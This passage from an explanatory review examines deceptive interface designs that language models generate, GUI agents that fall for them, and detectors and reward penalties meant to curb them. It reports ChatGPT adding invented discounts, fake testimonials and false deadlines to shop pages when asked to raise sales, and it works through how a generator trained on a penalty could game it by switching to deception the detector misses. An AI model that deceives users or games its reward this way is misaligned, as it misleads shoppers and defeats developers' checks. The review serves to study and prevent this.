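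The business rules raised the share of deceptive components from 52.5% to 68.3% and the total number of instances from 294 to 504. The user rules lowered the share to 46.7%, which was not a significant change.

A second study tested three other prompts on six components, using only Gemini and DeepSeek. The baseline for the same components and models was 54.2% deceptive. This fell to 48.6% with a plain instruction to avoid deceptive design, 45.8% with a definition of deception, and 38.9% with a list of human values, such as privacy and informed consent. The differences between the prompts were not statistically significant. The improvement from the human values came entirely from Gemini, which went from 22 deceptive components out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek stayed at 17.

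### Asking ChatGPT for more sales

*Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) studied how such designs develop over a conversation. Twenty participants used ChatGPT to build a page for an invented shoe shop, either a product catalogue or a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. They then asked it twice to improve the result for the business, for example by getting more people to buy the shop's own shoe. The researchers excluded conversations in which a participant named specific design elements or changes, or used words such as "force", so that the design decisions in the remaining conversations were left to ChatGPT.

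Six of the 20 first versions and all 20 final versions contained a deceptive design. The final versions had an average of five kinds per page and a maximum of nine. Common additions were invented discounts, customer testimonials and limited-time offers. ChatGPT often explained the psychology behind them, including the fear of missing out, but gave only one faint warning, that pre-ticked boxes could cause "negative reactions". Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked about morality, only four raised concerns, such as fake reviews.

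The study has no comparison group that asked for two rounds of general improvements, so some of the increase could come from repeated revision. Chen and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because it used a single request, either with or without the business rules.

Krauß and colleagues also tried the prompts from five of the conversations on other models. The final pages from Gemini 1.5 Flash had zero to two kinds of deceptive design, and those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two to six. However, Gemini sometimes described changes without making them. The models in both audits are several generations old by late 2026, so current models' rates could be quite different.

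### Training data, prompts and rewards

More than half of the baseline components in Chen and colleagues' audit contained a deceptive design, even though the prompt gave no business goal. Training data is a likely source. Krauß and colleagues cite a survey that found such designs on at least 11% of about 11,000 shopping websites, and a model trained on shopping websites will learn their designs. Developers also train these models on people's preferences between answers, so raters who liked eye-catching pages may have contributed. The audits can't separate these two influences. They show that the prompt also has an effect, since the same models produced more deceptive designs under the business rules.

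None of these studies trained a generator on an engagement reward and then measured deception. The closest is Chen and colleagues' business condition, which stated engagement metrics as goals in the prompt. Training on the metrics themselves would probably have a stronger effect, because the generator would learn which designs raise sales from measured results instead of relying on what its training text says about them. Those results could favor deception, since an aggressive deceptive design nearly quadrupled acceptance in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

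A direct test would be to train two copies of the same generator, rewarding one for sign-ups and the other for whether users got what they asked for. Annotators could then count the deceptive designs in both sets of pages without knowing which copy made each page. The test would also show whether the second reward removes deceptive designs that the generator produced before training.

### What the predictors would make of a countdown timer

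Suppose a generated shop page has a countdown timer that restarts whenever someone reloads the page. If the timer is neat and legible, nothing about it should lower the UIClip score. A saliency model would predict that people look at it, which counts as success if the developer wants attention on the offer. The timer might also let a dead button pass simple interaction tests like VisRL's, which accept an action if the page's elements change afterwards. A running timer changes every second, so the test would need to ignore parts of the page that were already changing.

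The timer is deceptive because its deadline is false, and a screenshot can't show that. An agent could reload the page to see whether the countdown restarts. Someone would have to check a claim such as "only three left" against the shop's stock records.

Some other deceptive designs are easier to catch, such as pop-ups without a close button, which the small model trained on UXBench checks for.

Neither audit scored its pages with these predictors, so most of this is inference, but it would be easy to check. Chen and colleagues released all their components with the annotations. A developer could use a predictor to score deceptive and clean versions of the same component generated by the same model. If the deceptive versions score higher, training on that predictor would make them more common. The comparison could not cover the deal banners from the first study, because none of them was clean.

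### Agents that fall for the same tricks

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six computer-use agents on 16 kinds of deceptive design. They recorded separately whether an agent's written reasoning mentioned the manipulation and whether its actions avoided it. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation even though they were using the page, and when they did recognise it, they still tended to put finishing the task first. While subscribing to a content creator, one agent based on GPT-4o agreed to personalised advertising because it took this to be a required step.

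Human supervision improved avoidance of deceptive designs but did not solve the problem. People who watched the agent had more to keep track of, and their attention narrowed.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on real shopping and travel websites. A browser extension inserted deceptive elements while 29 people and five agents carried out ordinary tasks, such as adding a jacket to a cart. Twenty-five of the 29 people believed the elements belonged to the websites. The table shows how often people and agents avoided seven of the nine kinds of deceptive element.

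| Deceptive design | People | Five agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis on the option the shop prefers | 100% | 95–100% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 66–100% |
| Wording that induces guilt | 85% | 83–97% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60% | 45–84% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |

Overall, people avoided 67.5% and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and any agent on any single kind, and suggest that agents could stand in for people like their participants. But the samples were small (the 44% for preselected options has a margin of error of about 17 points), so the study could easily have missed real differences. The participants were also young, well educated and used to shopping online, and in other research, older and less educated people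 were more susceptible.

The form of the agent's input also affected the results. Three of the agents received a list of the page's elements along with the screenshot, and they avoided at least 93% of pop-ups, partly because the list included close buttons that were hard to see. The two agents that received only screenshots avoided 66%. However, two of the three agents with element lists did worse than the screenshot-only agents at avoiding disguised advertisements. In some cases, the marked area around a button left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

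If an agent scores a page from its own account of the visit, its susceptibility to deceptive design can distort the score. Suppose a gas company's payment page has boiler insurance already selected. An agent that overlooks the tick box pays the bill, reports that the task went smoothly and gives the page a high score. Training a generator on that score would not penalize it for preselecting insurance.

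The same mistake is useful if the developer instead scores the outcome, with a check like GENUI-Harness's, because the unrequested insurance then makes the page lose its reward. This works only if the agent is about as easy to mislead as a person. An agent that reads the page's code and always finds the close button would complete the task on a page where many people would get stuck.

A developer can test a judge before relying on it by showing it two versions of a page that differ only in the deceptive element. The judge should give the deceptive version a lower score. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test agents on misleading charts. It keeps the task, the available actions and the scoring the same, so that a change in the agent's action can be traced to the chart.

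### Detectors of deceptive design

Developers can also train a model to detect deception directly. Mehta and colleagues trained their critic on 19 principles, five of which concern deceptive design. The table gives the critic's F1 on each of the five before and after training.

| Deceptive design | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusing consent questions | 62% | 100% |
| Wording that induces guilt | 53% | 97% |
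| Hidden costs | 77% | 97% |
| No visible way to cancel | 29% | 95% |
| Misdirection through visual emphasis | 3% | 55% |

The critic reads the page's code as well as its screenshots, so it can detect small print that UIClip's resizing would make illegible. It does worst at detecting misdirection, which requires comparing how strongly two options stand out. Visual steering of this broad type was the most common strategy in Chen and colleagues' audit. The high scores may not carry over to real pages, because the test pages also had planted faults and no person verified the labels.

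*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.895 on 2,100 web pages for a detector that combines a language classifier with fixed rules. One rule flags a close button with less than 30% opacity, and another flags a task that takes more than three extra clicks. The detector wrongly flagged some assertive but legitimate marketing pop-ups and cookie notices, and it missed deception several clicks into a site, where a cancellation process would be.

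An agent can check a multi-step process for deceptive designs from beginning to end. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested an agent on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. The agent went through the pages where people exercise their legal rights over that data, gathered evidence at each step and classified possible deceptive designs. They examined how consistently the agent completed the process and how reproducible its classifications were. Reproducibility also matters when a detector is used as a reward, because classifications that change between runs add noise to training.

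Detecting a deceptive design doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o was asked to make website elements less manipulative. It removed the code for possible deceptive designs in 45% of cases and sometimes introduced new ones.

### A penalty or a hard limit

Mehta and colleagues have not tested their critic as a reward. The simplest way to use a detector in one is a penalty:

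reward = quality score − λ × (1 if the detector flags the page, otherwise 0),

where λ is the size of the penalty. A hard limit instead gives every flagged page a reward of zero.

Suppose an honest page has a quality score of 0.7 and a deceptive version scores 1.0, because the score includes sign-ups or comes from a judge that rates bold offers highly. The detector wrongly flags 5% of honest pages, and λ is 0.5. The deceptive version's average reward then depends on how often the detector catches it.

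| | Honest page | Deceptive, caught 95% of the time | Deceptive, caught 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detector | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty | 0.675 | 0.525 | 0.80 |
| Hard limit | 0.665 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

With the penalty, the generator does best by using the kind of deception that the detector usually misses. In general, deception increases the generator's reward if it raises the score by more than λ times the difference between the two flagging rates. If the detector catches some kinds of deception better than others, the generator could therefore switch from guilt-inducing wording to misdirection without reducing deception overall. A larger λ helps, as does the hard limit in this example, but neither works against a design that the detector always misses. Reinforcement learning is likely to find such designs if they exist, so people would need to inspect pages throughout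 training and add the missed cases to the detector's training data.

Hard limits can also stall training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of pages that all score zero. Deal banners could easily produce such groups, since all 72 in the audit were deceptive. A developer could start with a penalty for each deceptive design, so that a banner with one scores higher than a banner with three, and introduce the hard limit once the generator produces some banners with none.

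An ordinary program can replace the learned detector for several deceptive designs. It can check that no paid option is selected in advance, that every pop-up has a working close button, and that cancelling takes no more steps than joining. Such rules are harder to fool than a learned detector, and a developer can see exactly why a page failed.

### Persuasion and deception

One objection is that no clear line separates persuasion from deception, so any detector will penalize legitimate selling. Krauß and colleagues describe a continuum proposed by Harry Brignull, who coined the term "dark pattern". At one end are interfaces that serve users even at the expense of revenue, and at the other are designs that are clearly deceptive but legal. A bright "Buy" button lies between them. Good usability can also look like manipulation. When Chen and colleagues included user rules calling for highly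 visible functions, some models produced the vivid banners that the annotators counted as deceptive.

The objection is convincing for colour and emphasis. The detector's mistakes probably also matter least for these designs, at least for experienced shoppers, since SusBench participants avoided the emphasised option every time. The objection is much less convincing for hidden fees, preselected extras and false deadlines. A shop can persuade people with a real discount, but an invented deadline gives them false information, however well the page presents it.

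The law offers a standard for many of the clearer cases. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers practices that "materially distort or impair" people's ability to make free and informed choices. Regulators interviewed about automated detection also focus on whether a design breaks the law, as the title of *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) indicates. The law is only a minimum standard, because Brignull's continuum includes deception that is legal.

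Agreement between people is another reason to think the distinction is workable. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an alpha of 0.82, while designers choosing the better of two screens in DesignPref reached 0.25. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators had first worked out shared definitions and the designers were expressing personal preferences. Still, a developer could apply hard limits only to designs that trained annotators consistently call deceptive, and for disputed designs, test whether customers understood what they had bought.
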